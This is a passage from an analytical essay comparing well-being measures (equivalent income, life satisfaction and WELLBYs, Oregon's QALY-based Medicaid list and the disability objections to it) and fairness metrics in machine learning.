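In February 2022, Burone and Decancq surveyed 2,050 Dutch adults, describing lives by household income per person, health and social relations. They asked each respondent to choose between their present life and an imaginary one with perfect health, perfect social relations and a lower income. Respondents could also answer "I don't know".

The procedure works like a guessing game. For Ben, taking only health into account, it would start with half his income:

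| Question | Imaginary income with full health | Ben prefers | His figure lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | His present life | 20,000 and 40,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 | The imaginary life | 20,000 and 30,000 |
| 3 | 25,000 | His present life | 25,000 and 30,000 |
| 4 | 27,500 | His present life | 27,500 and 30,000 |

Each answer halves the range, so ten answers would narrow it to about 40. Most Dutch respondents ended up with a range only a few euros wide. But 26 percent said at some point that they didn't know, which ended the questions and often left a very wide range.

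Those wide ranges change who counts as worst off. Only 42 percent of the people in the bottom tenth by their lower bounds were also in the bottom tenth by their upper bounds. (Elsewhere the paper puts the overlap at 45 percent.) The people in the bottom tenth also look quite different:

| | Everyone | Bottom tenth by lower bound | By midpoint | By upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,798 | €1,606 | €1,111 | €1,075 |
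| Health, 0 to 100 | 71 | 57 | 58 | 59 |
| Answered "I don't know" | 26% | 65% | 32% | 20% |

Using the lower bound to protect anyone who might be badly off gave people with fairly ordinary incomes priority over people who were clearly poor. It also raised the measured inequality of well-being by about five points on the Gini scale of 0 to 100.

Part of this result comes from the way the survey fills in the bounds. Suppose Ben's true range is 28,000 to 35,000. He prefers his present life to 20,000 with full health, but can't answer the second question, because 30,000 is inside his range. The survey then stops and records a range from 20,000 to 40,000. Someone who can't answer the first question gets a range from zero to her full income. About 5 percent of respondents couldn't answer it, so they could make up around half of the bottom tenth when people are ranked by lower bound, though they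 never said their lives were anywhere near that bad. Researchers could find the true bounds by asking a few more questions after each "I don't know." The choice of *u* would still matter, as it does for Ben's true range, but probably for fewer people.

It is also unclear why people answered "I don't know". Burone and Decancq think the answer mostly reflects real difficulty in comparing lives. People took longer over the questions they couldn't answer, and less healthy people, for whom perfect health was a more distant prospect, gave this answer more often. But people who found the questions unclear were also much more likely to give it, so some of them may not have understood what they were being asked.

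An office that doesn't want to pick a value for *u* can rank only the pairs whose order is the same for every value, much as Sen does with ranges of weights. About 88 percent of pairs in the Dutch data meet this condition. The office could also agree on a narrower range of values. If *u* is between 0.25 and 0.5, for instance, Ben scores between 29,750 and 31,500 and always ranks above Ana.

### More of everything, but worse off

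Equivalent income can conflict with dominance even when everyone gives an exact figure. Suppose Ana has an income of 30,000 and slight ill health, which she would give up 8,000 to be rid of. Cem has an income of 25,000 and is much sicker, but he would give up only 1,000 to be healthy. Ana's equivalent income is 22,000 and Cem's is 24,000, so Cem ranks above Ana even though she has more money and better health.

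Burone and Decancq (2023), in *Measuring multidimensional well-being when preferences differ*, accept this and keep dominance only for people who meet the standard. Between two people in full health, the one with more money is better off. For everyone else, preferences decide. The cycle involving Mia and Noor showed that an index of primary goods can't always respect both dominance and people's own preferences. The same conflict arises when a government compares whole arrangements for a society:

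| | Ana gets | Cem gets |
|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | 31,000 and health of 0.5 | 21,000 and health of 0.9 |
| Second arrangement | 20,000 and health of 0.8 | 30,000 and health of 0.4 |

An official who looks only at the figures will favour the first arrangement. It has one life with an income of 31,000 and health of 0.5, and another with 21,000 and 0.9. The corresponding lives in the second arrangement are worse on both counts, with 30,000 and 0.4, and 20,000 and 0.8. But Ana, who cares mostly about health, prefers the second arrangement because her health there is 0.8 rather than 0.5. Cem, who cares mostly about money, also prefers it because his income there is 30,000 rather than 21,000. By choosing the first, the official would make both of them worse off by their own judgement.

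This violates the Pareto principle, which says that an arrangement is better if everyone prefers it. *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* (Fleurbaey and Trannoy, 2003) proves that as soon as two people have different preferences, no ranking of arrangements can satisfy the Pareto principle and always agree with the official's way of comparing figures. The conflict remains even if the official holds only the plausible principle that it is never worse to transfer goods from someone who has more of everything to someone who has less of everything, as long as the giver stays ahead. If the total amount of each good is fixed, this transfer principle is compatible with the Pareto principle for two people, but not for three.

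Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, show that Sen's method still faces the conflict between dominance and the Pareto principle, even though it ranks people only when every acceptable set of weights agrees. If one person has more of everything, all positive weights agree that she is better off, so his method always includes dominance. They prove that dominance conflicts with the Pareto principle unless everyone has the same preferences. The conflict arises from pairs in which one person has more of everything, so leaving other pairs unranked doesn't avoid it.

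Whether to give up dominance or preferences depends partly on how far the preferences can be trusted. Fleurbaey and Trannoy think that comparing bundles directly still makes sense when people's preferences are unknown or it would be wrong to rely on them. They mention the illegal trade in kidneys, which shows what poor people will accept for an organ, though few would want a government to use that price.

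Cem's 1,000 raises a similar doubt. He may not mind being ill, but he may also be unable to spare more from an income of 25,000, or he may have stopped imagining what good health would be like. An office that gave Ana the grant for the worst-off resident would struggle to explain it to him. I expect most people would side with dominance here unless the office had good evidence that his figure reflected a settled view of his own life.

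### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

Life satisfaction data are much easier to collect than equivalent income data. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) gives the wording of the British question: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely". The question doesn't require people to put a price on anything or researchers to list the parts of life that matter.

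British officials use people's reported life satisfaction to judge whether a policy is worth its cost. Their unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing year, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. Raising one person's life satisfaction by two points for a year adds two WELLBYs, and so does raising twenty people's by a tenth of a point for a year.

Officials convert WELLBYs to pounds to compare them with costs. The standard value is £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, according to the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the lower end matches, as closely as possible, the value the government already put on a year of life in good health. The upper end comes from research on what people would pay for higher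 life satisfaction. Isaac Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, gives the current value as £15,920 in 2024 prices. Parkes adds that the method has no equivalent for children, and proposes one.

Suppose a scheme costing £1 million would find work for 100 unemployed people for a year. World Wellbeing Movement's *The 2026 UK Wellbeing Report* (2026) reports that becoming unemployed goes with an average drop of 0.7 points. If finding work reverses the drop, the scheme adds 70 WELLBYs, worth about £1.11 million at the standard value, which is more than it costs. If the lower end of the range has risen in line with the standard value, it is now about £12,250 per WELLBY, and the benefit falls to about £860,000. The decision therefore depends on whether to use the standard value, which is an average of two quite different kinds of evidence.

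Small changes in average life satisfaction are worth large sums of money across a country. British life satisfaction fell from 7.71 in 2019 to 7.51 in 2025. For every million people, this 0.2-point fall is a loss of 200,000 WELLBYs a year, or about £3.2 billion.

Adding up WELLBYs combines a measure of well-being with a rule for distributing it. A rise from 2 to 3 counts the same as a rise from 8 to 9. A government could keep the measure but give more weight to people with low scores, as the difference principle would do in an extreme form.

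The method has official standing but little momentum. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that in June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she would update the 2021 guidance. Reeves answered that February's new edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising spending, had reaffirmed the importance of well-being, but she didn't announce any new guidance. Some funders of charities are also interested in a common unit for comparing very different projects. The Unjournal, which held a workshop on the subject, warns that each step from a study's results to a funding decision involves assumptions that can introduce error.

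### Whether one person's 7 is another person's 7

The WELLBY treats a point of life satisfaction as the same amount of well-being for everyone. Decancq and Neumann explain why this is doubtful. When people rate their life satisfaction, they judge how their life compares with other lives they might have had, and then translate that judgement into a number. Two people can make the same judgements but give different numbers.

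Suppose Ben has a twin with the same income, health and preferences. Ben never rates anything above 8 out of 10, so he rates his satisfaction with life at 6, while his twin answers 8. Adler and Decancq hold that people with the same circumstances and the same preferences are equally well off. Equivalent income gives Ben and his twin the same score, but life satisfaction gives Ben a lower one.

There is direct evidence that people use the scale differently. In a survey reported in 2023, the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues included questions with the same correct answer for everyone. Respondents' ratings still varied substantially, and the differences were correlated with characteristics such as age. Correcting for these differences changed some, but not all, standard findings about well-being.

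Age shows how hard it is to tell the two steps apart. In German data, Decancq and Neumann find that life satisfaction is lowest at about 47, after allowing for income, health and other circumstances. They suggest that people lower their hopes in middle age and then report higher satisfaction with the same life. But life may also be harder at about 47, and the scores would look the same under either explanation.

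In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more basic objection, which applies even if everyone uses the scale in the same way. The answers show only an order. An 8 is better than a 7, but nobody knows by how much. Suppose everyone in one town answers 7, while in another town half the people answer 5 and half answer 8:

| | Average if the answers 5, 7 and 8 stand for 5, 7 and 8 | Average if they stand for 5, 7 and 10 |
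|---|---|---|
| First town | 7 | 7 |
| Second town | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Both readings keep the answers in the right order, but they differ on which town is happier on average. Bond and Lang reversed the standard results in nine well-known areas of happiness research by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible. They also tested whether different groups report happiness in the same way, and consistently found that the groups don't.

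The objection is serious for the WELLBY, which depends on the sizes of the steps as well as their order. One of several later replies from other researchers is to compare medians instead of averages, because stretching the scale can't change which person is in the middle. The median is 7 in the first town under both readings. This answers Bond and Lang's point about order, but the Treasury can't add up medians to get a total benefit.

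Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik asked how unequal the steps would have to be to reverse a result. For most of the influences researchers care about, they found that a reversal in German data was either impossible or needed an implausibly distorted scale. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used response times, assuming that people answer faster when they are far from the borderline between two answers. They reported in 2023 that some of the usual statistical assumptions failed, but the overall direction of the results mostly held. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found in 2022 that people's ratings predict whether they will leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, and that the relationship is close to a straight line.

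These replies make it hard to dismiss research on life satisfaction altogether. If people who report low scores go on to leave their jobs and partners, the scores carry information, and it would be surprising if rescaling them showed that unemployment was good for people. But most of the replies concern the direction of an effect across thousands of people, whereas a price of £15,920 per point depends on its size. The scale works well on average, but that does little to help an office compare Ana's 7 with Ben's 6.

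### Getting used to hardship

People often adapt to bad circumstances. Sen's example, which Decancq and Neumann repeat, is a battered housewife who reports that she is happy. If we judged her well-being by her answer, we would conclude that she needs no help. The opposite problem arises with a person who has expensive tastes and is dissatisfied with a life that most people would envy.

How far people adapt depends a good deal on what happens to them. Andrew Clark and colleagues followed people in the German survey over many years and reported in 2008 that most of those whose spouse died eventually returned to about their earlier level of life satisfaction. Unemployment continued to lower life satisfaction, particularly for men. The evidence on disability is mixed. In 2007, Richard Lucas found lasting losses and little adaptation in German and British data. A year later, Oswald and Nattavudh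 Powdthavee estimated from British data that people recover about half of the loss from a moderate disability and about a third of the loss from a severe one.

The number of WELLBYs lost depends on how quickly people recover. In Britain, widowhood and unemployment are each associated with an average drop of 0.7 points in life satisfaction. If a drop of that size fades evenly over five years, the loss is 1.75 WELLBYs, compared with 3.5 if it lasts the whole five years. The Treasury would therefore value preventing five years of unemployment twice as much as preventing a bereavement that people recover from over the same period, though a widow might rank the two differently.

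After someone loses the use of her legs, her life satisfaction score may recover because her life improves as she learns new skills, adapts her home and makes new friends. The higher score is then right, and ignoring it would be insulting to her. But her score may also recover because she expects less, and using it would then put her at a disadvantage for making the best of things. Researchers can't tell these causes apart from the answer to a single question, and most people's recovery is probably a mixture of both.

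Adaptation can distort equivalent income too. If Cem has got used to being ill, he may be willing to give up less income for good health, which makes him look better off. But a question about trading income for health at least makes him think about being well, which the satisfaction question doesn't.

### Five measures of the same Germans

These disagreements would matter less if all the measures identified the same people as worst off. Decancq and Neumann tested whether they do, using five measures and a 2010 survey of 14,027 German adults. The measures were income, life satisfaction, equivalent income, a measure based on gambles, and a composite index of income, health and unemployment.

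The gamble measure scores Ana's present life against a gamble between the best and worst lives in the comparison. If she would find her life exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of the best and a 30 percent chance of the worst, her score is 0.7. Cautious people need better odds before they will gamble, so they score higher than bold people with the same life. The survey had no questions about such gambles, so the researchers approximated the scores from people's general willingness to take risks.

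For each measure they looked at the lowest 9.2 percent, which is the share of people who rated their lives at 4 or below. If the measures had agreed perfectly, the same 9.2 percent would have been at the bottom every time. In fact only 0.87 percent of people were in the bottom group on all five, and more than 24 percent were in it on at least one. The groups were also quite different:

| Measure | People in the bottom group |
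|---|---|
| Income | Often unemployed, with little education and no partner |
| Composite index | About 70 percent unemployed |
| Life satisfaction | Incomes not far below average, often sad, with a poor opinion of themselves |
| Equivalent income | More than half disabled, average age 62 |
| Gambles | Much like equivalent income, but more willing to take risks |

A government that targeted help by income would reach many unemployed people, while one that used equivalent income would reach many sick pensioners. Only 2.04 percent of people were at the bottom on both income and life satisfaction, compared with the 0.85 percent expected by chance.

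The 0.87 percent figure probably exaggerates how much the ideas behind the measures conflict. Life satisfaction is measured by a single answer on a single day, and someone who answers 4 one week might answer 6 the next. This random variation moves people in and out of the bottom group and reduces the overlap, whatever the measure is supposed to capture.

However, some of the agreement comes from the measures' shared data and estimates. The composite index, equivalent income and the gamble measure all use the same three facts about each person, and the last two also use the same estimates of people's preferences. So it isn't surprising that 4.6 percent of people, half of each measure's bottom group, were in the bottom group on all three.

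The preferences weren't really individual either. The survey didn't ask people how much income they would give up for better health, so the researchers estimated this from life satisfaction. If an extra 1,000 of income went with the same rise in satisfaction as a certain improvement in health, they treated the two as equally valuable. They let the value of income vary only by sex, age and whether people lived with a partner. Ben's equivalent income would then reflect what men like him care about on average, which may differ from what he cares about. A study that used each person's own answers could find more agreement or less. Earlier research also found little overlap between income, life satisfaction and equivalent income in Russia, so the disagreement isn't unique to Germany.

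### What outsiders can check

Ben's equivalent income of 28,000 is his income of 40,000 minus the 12,000 he says he would give up. The tax office can confirm his income, but only Ben knows whether he would really give up 12,000. Researchers can ask him again a month later, or use a different method and compare the results, but neither check would reveal that he was exaggerating to look worse off. If the office uses the lower bound, he can look worse off without inventing a figure. Burone and Decancq note that people would then have a reason to say "I don't know".

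An office could reduce the problem by using group averages, as in the German study. It would publish a table of what people typically give up for each level of health, and an auditor could then work out Ben's score from his income and medical record. But the score would no longer follow his own preferences, and following them was the reason for using equivalent income.

An individual's life satisfaction is even harder to check. An outsider can confirm that Ben answered 6, but has no record or calculation to check that answer against. Ben has little reason to lie if the survey is anonymous and nothing depends on his answer, but he has a reason to report a lower score if that would get him a grant.

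Outsiders can check a claim about a programme, such as that a job scheme adds 70 WELLBYs, much more thoroughly than they can check Ben's 6. They can inspect the sample and the questions, repeat the survey, and see whether people who took part became more satisfied than similar people who didn't. They can also redo the Treasury's multiplication with £10,000 or £16,000 in place of £13,000. But they still have to assume that a point means roughly the same from one person to the next.

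## Oregon's ranking of medical treatments

Governments have also used survey scores to decide which medical treatments to pay for. In 1989 Oregon set out to rank treatments in public and use the ranking to determine what Medicaid, the health programme for poor Americans, would cover there. Its first ranking gave each treatment a single number, based partly on how residents scored different states of health.

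In 1987, Oregon stopped paying for organ transplants, and Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, died while his family was raising money for one. Many other poor people had no cover, because families on welfare generally qualified only if their income was below half the federal poverty line. Under a 1989 law, the state would cover every legal resident with an income up to the poverty line, but for fewer treatments. A commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would fund as many as it could afford, starting from the top. If money ran short, the state could drop treatments from the bottom of the list but couldn't remove people or cut doctors' fees.

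The commission made a serious effort to consult the public. *Priority setting in health care* reports eleven public hearings, 47 town meetings and a telephone survey before the first ranking. Health advocate Paul Terdal later sent Oregon's legislature the main federal documents on what followed, in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024). They include a 1992 evaluation by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress. The evaluation found that about two thirds of the people at the town meetings worked in health care, so the meetings didn't represent the public very well.

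### From survey answers to a rank

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a score for the person's health during it. Full health scores 1 and death scores 0. Five years at 0.8 therefore count as four QALYs, the same as four years in full health.

To get the scores, interviewers telephoned 1,001 Oregonians and asked them to imagine living permanently with various symptoms and limitations. People rated each from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. Someone who rated the best health at 90 and trouble talking at 72 had put the loss from trouble talking at 18 points. The commission averaged the losses and divided them by 100:

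| State of health | Average loss | Score for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing glasses or contact lenses | 0.055 | 0.945 |
| Itchy rash over large areas | 0.297 | 0.703 |
| Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea | 0.370 | 0.630 |
| Using a walker or wheelchair without help | 0.373 | 0.627 |
| Trouble with drugs or alcohol | 0.455 | 0.545 |

Respondents thus rated using a wheelchair as about as bad as having stomach trouble. It is unclear how reliable this result is, because over a third of the survey's responses were inconsistent.

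Panels of clinicians then estimated how patients with each condition would be doing after five years, with and without treatment. These were their estimates for surgery on children with chronic ear infections:

| State after five years | Score | Without surgery | With surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| Limited recreation and trouble learning | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
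| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Average score | | 0.721 | 0.962 |

Surgery raises the average score by 0.241. The commission assumed that the gain would last 69 years, which makes 16.6 QALYs. The operation cost $1,500, so each QALY cost about $90. In general,

cost per QALY = cost ÷ (gain in score × years the gain lasts)

and treatments with the lowest cost per QALY went to the top of the list.

The formula is easy to check, but its results depend on the estimates used. One estimate, that chronic ear infections kill 15 percent of untreated children within five years, is hard to believe. If surgery prevented no deaths, and the extra 14 percent would have been healthy without it, the gain would be only 0.101 and a QALY would cost about $215. The commission also assumed that everyone lives to 75, so a lifelong benefit from a treatment that people typically need at 70 counted for five years.

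### Tooth caps and surgery for ectopic pregnancy

The commission released its first list in May 1990, and some of the results caused an outcry. The physician David Hadorn (1991), in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*, drew attention to two pairs of neighbours on it:

| Treatment | Gain in score | Years | Cost | Cost per QALY | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth capping | 0.08 | 4 | $38 | $117.60 | 371 |
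| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | $117.80 | 372 |
| Splints for a jaw disorder | 0.16 | 5 | $99 | $122.20 | 376 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $122.50 | 377 |

(The gains are rounded, so recalculating the cost per QALY from them gives slightly different results.) In an ectopic pregnancy, the embryo grows outside the womb, and without treatment the woman can bleed to death.

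The formula credits one operation with about 34 QALYs and one tooth cap with about a third of a QALY, so it doesn't imply that a cap does as much good as the surgery. But for the price of one operation the state could cap about 105 teeth, which would also yield about 34 QALYs in total. If the aim is to get the most QALYs for the money, the two treatments are about equally good ways to spend $4,015.

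Few people would let a woman die in order to cap 105 teeth. Hadorn attributed the outcry to the "rule of rescue", the duty people feel to save an identifiable person from death when they can. Better estimates could have separated these two treatments. If a cap lasted three years instead of four, for example, it would cost about $157 per QALY and rank well below the surgery. But any other treatment that produced a hundredth of a QALY for less than $1.17 would still outrank the surgery. The problem therefore lies partly in ranking treatments by cost per QALY, which lets small benefits to many people add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. The state could have kept QALYs as its measure and given extra weight to people in danger of dying.

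### Categories and judgement

The commission abandoned the formula. DiPrete and Coffman's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* calls the formula's results unsatisfactory and describes the later approach, which began by ranking broad categories of care.

For the 1991 list, the commissioners sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories by consensus, drawing on what they had heard at the public meetings. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery, such as removing an appendix, came first. Maternity care came second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery came third. Treatments that do little for quality of life came last. Within each category, the commissioners ranked treatments by the gain in score, without considering cost. They then went through the list line by line and moved treatments that seemed out of place.

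The final list had 709 condition-treatment pairs, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587. Staff thought that the last review had moved about a quarter of the pairs. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that it had moved more than half of them by at least 25 places, and nearly a quarter by at least 100. The review moved 30 treatments above the funding line and 30 below it.

The 1991 list was more sensible than the 1990 list but harder to check. Anyone with the 1990 figures could have recalculated a treatment's rank and challenged the estimates behind it. In 1991, a patient could see that her treatment was on line 600 but might not be able to find out why. OTA found that the gains in score, which had taken much work to collect, had surprisingly little effect on the final order.

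Both lists also gave the same rank to everyone with the same condition and treatment, even when the patients were very different. Under such a ranking, some patients who would do very well with a treatment go without it, while others with a worse outlook get theirs.

### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal permission because the federal government pays part of the cost of Medicaid. In August 1992 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused. Its secretary, Louis Sullivan, said that the ranking gave less value to the life of a disabled person than to that of someone without a disability, and therefore conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act, a civil rights law passed in 1990.

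Sullivan's department objected mainly to the telephone survey. People without a disability tend to rate life with it lower than people who have it do, and the commission had reported this pattern. Oregon replied that the survey had a limited effect. But in the state's own analysis, replacing the survey scores with a constant 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

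The department also objected to some of the commissioners' own judgements, such as the importance they gave to "ability to function". It questioned why the list funded liver transplants for most people with cirrhosis, on line 366, but not for people whose cirrhosis came from alcoholism, on line 690. HHS said Oregon could require evidence that patients would have support to stop drinking, but couldn't refuse them because of the diagnosis alone.

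Oregon dropped the survey and ranked treatments by how well they prevented death, then by whether they left patients free of symptoms, and then by cost. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993 on condition that the state also drop the symptom test, which favoured patients who would recover completely over those who would survive with a disability. The programme began in February 1994.

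### When ten years count as six

Suppose two operations each cost $60,000 and give patients ten more years of life. After the first, patients are in full health. After the second, they use a wheelchair and have a quality-of-life score of 0.6, close to the Oregon survey's figure. The first operation produces ten QALYs at $6,000 each, and the second produces six at $10,000 each. A state that pays up to $8,000 per QALY will fund only the first operation, and the patients who need the second will die.

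The patients in the second group have a strong complaint. They must choose between life in a wheelchair and death, and most would presumably choose to live, as the others would. Yet the state gives their ten years less weight because people surveyed by telephone thought life in a wheelchair sounded bad.

Defenders of QALYs can reply that quality clearly matters. Many people would rather have eight healthy years than ten in severe pain, and a measure that ignored this would give no value to pain relief. This is a good reason to use health scores when a patient is choosing between treatments for herself. But her willingness to give up two years of her own life doesn't show that someone else's life is worth less to save.

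Another reply is to fix the scores by asking disabled people themselves, though some may have adapted by expecting less. If wheelchair users gave a score of 0.9, ten more years would count as nine. But the higher score makes a cure look less valuable:

| Score for life in a wheelchair | Ten more years of that life | Ten years of walking again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 QALYs | 4 QALYs |
| 0.9 | 9 QALYs | 1 QALY |

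The two columns always add up to ten, so a state that uses a single score can't fully value a disabled person's life and also take a cure for her disability seriously, even if she wants both.

A low score counts against disabled people when the state maximises total QALYs, but it would be a reason to treat them first under a rule that favoured the worst off. Such a rule would still need scores, so Pogge's objection about the stigma of official rankings would still apply.

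### Counting added years equally

Some analysts accept health scores for relief from illness but give every added year of life the same value. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, introduced a measure of this kind in 2018. It gives each added year a score of 0.851, about the average for the population. With 1 instead, to keep the arithmetic simple, the results look like this:

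| Treatment | QALYs | Equal-value years |
|---|---|---|
| Adds ten years in full health | 10 | 10 |
| Adds ten years at 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| Adds ten years at 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| Raises health from 0.6 to 0.9 for ten years, without lengthening life | 3 | 3 |

The two operations in the earlier example now have equal value, which answers the wheelchair users' complaint. But the measure no longer distinguishes a drug that gives a patient ten years at 0.9 from one that gives her ten years at 0.6. She would certainly choose the first, yet a state that used only equal-value years would have no reason to pay more for it. Ten years of unconsciousness would also count as much as ten years of good health.

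Equal-value years also have a less obvious disadvantage for people who need relief more than extra years. Ten added years at 0.6 are worth twice as much as the relief in the last row when measured in QALYs, but more than three times as much when measured in equal-value years. A limited budget would shift towards extending life and away from treatments that relieve pain or restore movement, which many disabled people want.

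An agency could use both measures, with QALYs to compare drugs for the same patients and equal-value years to compare different groups of patients. That seems better than using either alone, but the agency would still have to decide what to do when the measures conflict. For example, the better of the two drugs is worth three extra QALYs but no extra equal-value years.

### Open ranking and hidden rationing

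A state has limited money for health care whether or not it ranks treatments. Before the plan, Oregon rationed care by leaving people out of Medicaid, and nobody had to explain which of their illnesses would go untreated. The state expected the plan to cover about 120,600 more people by its fifth year. Other states short of money had cut whole types of service, such as prescription drugs or medical equipment, without asking how much good each did.

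An open ranking is also easier to challenge, which helps the people it treats unfairly. Because Oregon had documented its method, federal officials could show how much the telephone survey affected the ranking. A disabled person whose doctor privately decides that an operation isn't worthwhile has no such record to use as evidence.

However, the ranking applied only to poor people. Legislators decided where on the list coverage would stop, but their own insurance didn't depend on that decision. People accept limits on care more easily when those who set the limits are also subject to them.

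The results were more modest than either side expected. *The Ethics of Rationing of Critical Care Services* summarises research by the political scientist Jonathan Oberlander and colleagues, who found no widespread rationing in Oregon and no savings from the list. No other state copied it. Limiting services proved harder than planned, perhaps because everyone could see what the state was proposing to refuse. This openness may have protected patients but prevented the savings that the ranking was supposed to produce.

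### Limits in American law

Congress restricted the use of QALYs in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. AAFA (2023), a charity for people with asthma and allergies, quotes the provision in a letter to the government. A research institute created by the act may not use a cost per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for what care is cost-effective or recommended. The health secretary may not use such a measure as a threshold for coverage or payment in Medicare, the programme mainly for older people. The provision doesn't mention Medicaid, so it didn't apply to Oregon's list.

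HHS's rule *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) reaches further, applying to organisations that receive money from the department, including state Medicaid agencies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) prohibits them from using a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny people care or give them unequal access to it.

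Groom Law Group's *HHS Updates Regulations Implementing Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act* notes that the rule still allows uses of QALYs that don't discriminate. Because the rule covers only life extension, an agency could presumably keep using health scores to value relief from symptoms, as equal-value measures do. AAFA pointed out that the 2010 law isn't limited to life extension. The rule's text was unchanged in spring 2025 and still appears to be in force in 2026, although Texas and other states have sued over the rule, mainly because of its other provisions.

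Oregon's own law is stricter. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1508* (2024) bars the commission that now maintains the list from relying on any measure that "gives greater value to a year of life lived in perfect health" than to a year in worse health. The ban starts in January 2025, according to Gingerich's *Changes to HERC statute* (2024). The commission may still use patients' own ratings of pain or physical function in clinical trials. But read literally, the ban also covers equal-value measures, since they give a year in perfect health more value whenever a treatment improves health without lengthening life. The commission must also consider cost-effectiveness, so it has to compare what treatments achieve without putting all their benefits on one scale.

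### The end of the funding line

The ranking is about to lose its main purpose. Oregon Health Authority's *CMS Phase-out Plan for the Waiver Authority Related to the Prioritized List* (2026) says that CMS, the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, requires the state to give up its exemption from general Medicaid rules on the amount and scope of benefits by January 1, 2027. The list now has 641 lines, of which the state funds 470.

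Sandoe (2025), Oregon's Medicaid director, asked CMS in *Prioritized List Conversation Follow-Ups* whether the state could keep the list in another legal form. CMS answered in January 2026 that the list may still guide decisions about which treatments are medically necessary. But the state and its health plans may no longer refuse a treatment because it ranks below the funding line. The commission will keep reviewing evidence in public, and patients who are refused treatment will be able to appeal.

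The change will probably be smaller than it sounds. Since 2012, according to the Oregon Health Authority, CMS had not let the state move the line to reduce benefits, so the legislature could no longer use it to balance a budget. Sandoe adds that many of the treatments below the line wouldn't count as medically necessary in other states. Members will keep their current benefits, and the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* says they will gain necessary treatment for more conditions, including tension headaches and fibromyalgia. The state expects the additions to raise its payments to health plans by only about 0.7 percent, so the funding line was saving Oregon very little money by the end.

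## Predictive accuracy as a measure of fairness in machine learning

Oregon's first list ranked treatments by how many QALYs a dollar would buy, whoever received them. Engineers usually train machine-learning models in a similar way, by minimising the average error, whoever the errors affect. A small group can then get poor results without raising the average much. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye et al., 2025) cites a 2020 test of speech recognisers from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM, in which the error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers.

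Researchers in fair machine learning try to measure and reduce such gaps. In 2020 Lundgard, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that their measures share the fault Sen found in income and primary goods, because they record what people get from a system but not what it enables them to do.

### What the usual metrics compare

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and 100 people from each of two groups apply.

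| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, and would repay | 54 | 27 |
| Approved, but would not repay | 4 | 7 |
| All approvals | 58 | 34 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 90 |

The model classifies 90 percent of the people in each group correctly, so by accuracy it treats the groups equally. It also meets a test called equal opportunity, because it approves 90 percent of those who would repay in each group. But it fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. The second group's rate is 59 percent of the first group's, and a common legal rule of thumb treats a ratio above 80 percent as fair. All three tests require the groups to be equal, but on different measures.

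*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts commonly choose one metric and apply it to several protected characteristics. They have no clear guidelines for choosing it, and often follow the law or their organisation's habits.

### Lundgard's comparison

Lundgard asks whether a measure can be a single number, and whether it measures an end or a means to one. He then judges each measure by its sensitivity and publicity.

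| Measure | Can be one number? | Measures a means? | Sensitive? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Measures from machine learning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capabilities | No | No | Yes | Yes? |
| Welfare | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Accuracy counts as a means because people usually want an accurate model for what it helps them do, such as send a message or find a job. The question mark is there because Lundgard thinks capability measures can be public in theory but is less sure that they are in practice. Whether they are depends on how strict the requirement is and on whether the people affected can agree on which capabilities matter.

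Lundgard compares measures from machine learning to income rather than to Rawls's full list of primary goods. If Sen's criticism works against the full list, Lundgard expects it to work much better against accuracy alone.

### Job tests that some applicants can't use

Lundgard's first case is hiring through job websites, where software picks out promising candidates and sends them timed tests. He supposes that the software tries to correct for past discrimination by sending more tests to members of legally protected groups. Disabled people have particular reason to want such a correction, because in 2018 19 percent of disabled American adults had a job, compared with 66 percent of other adults.

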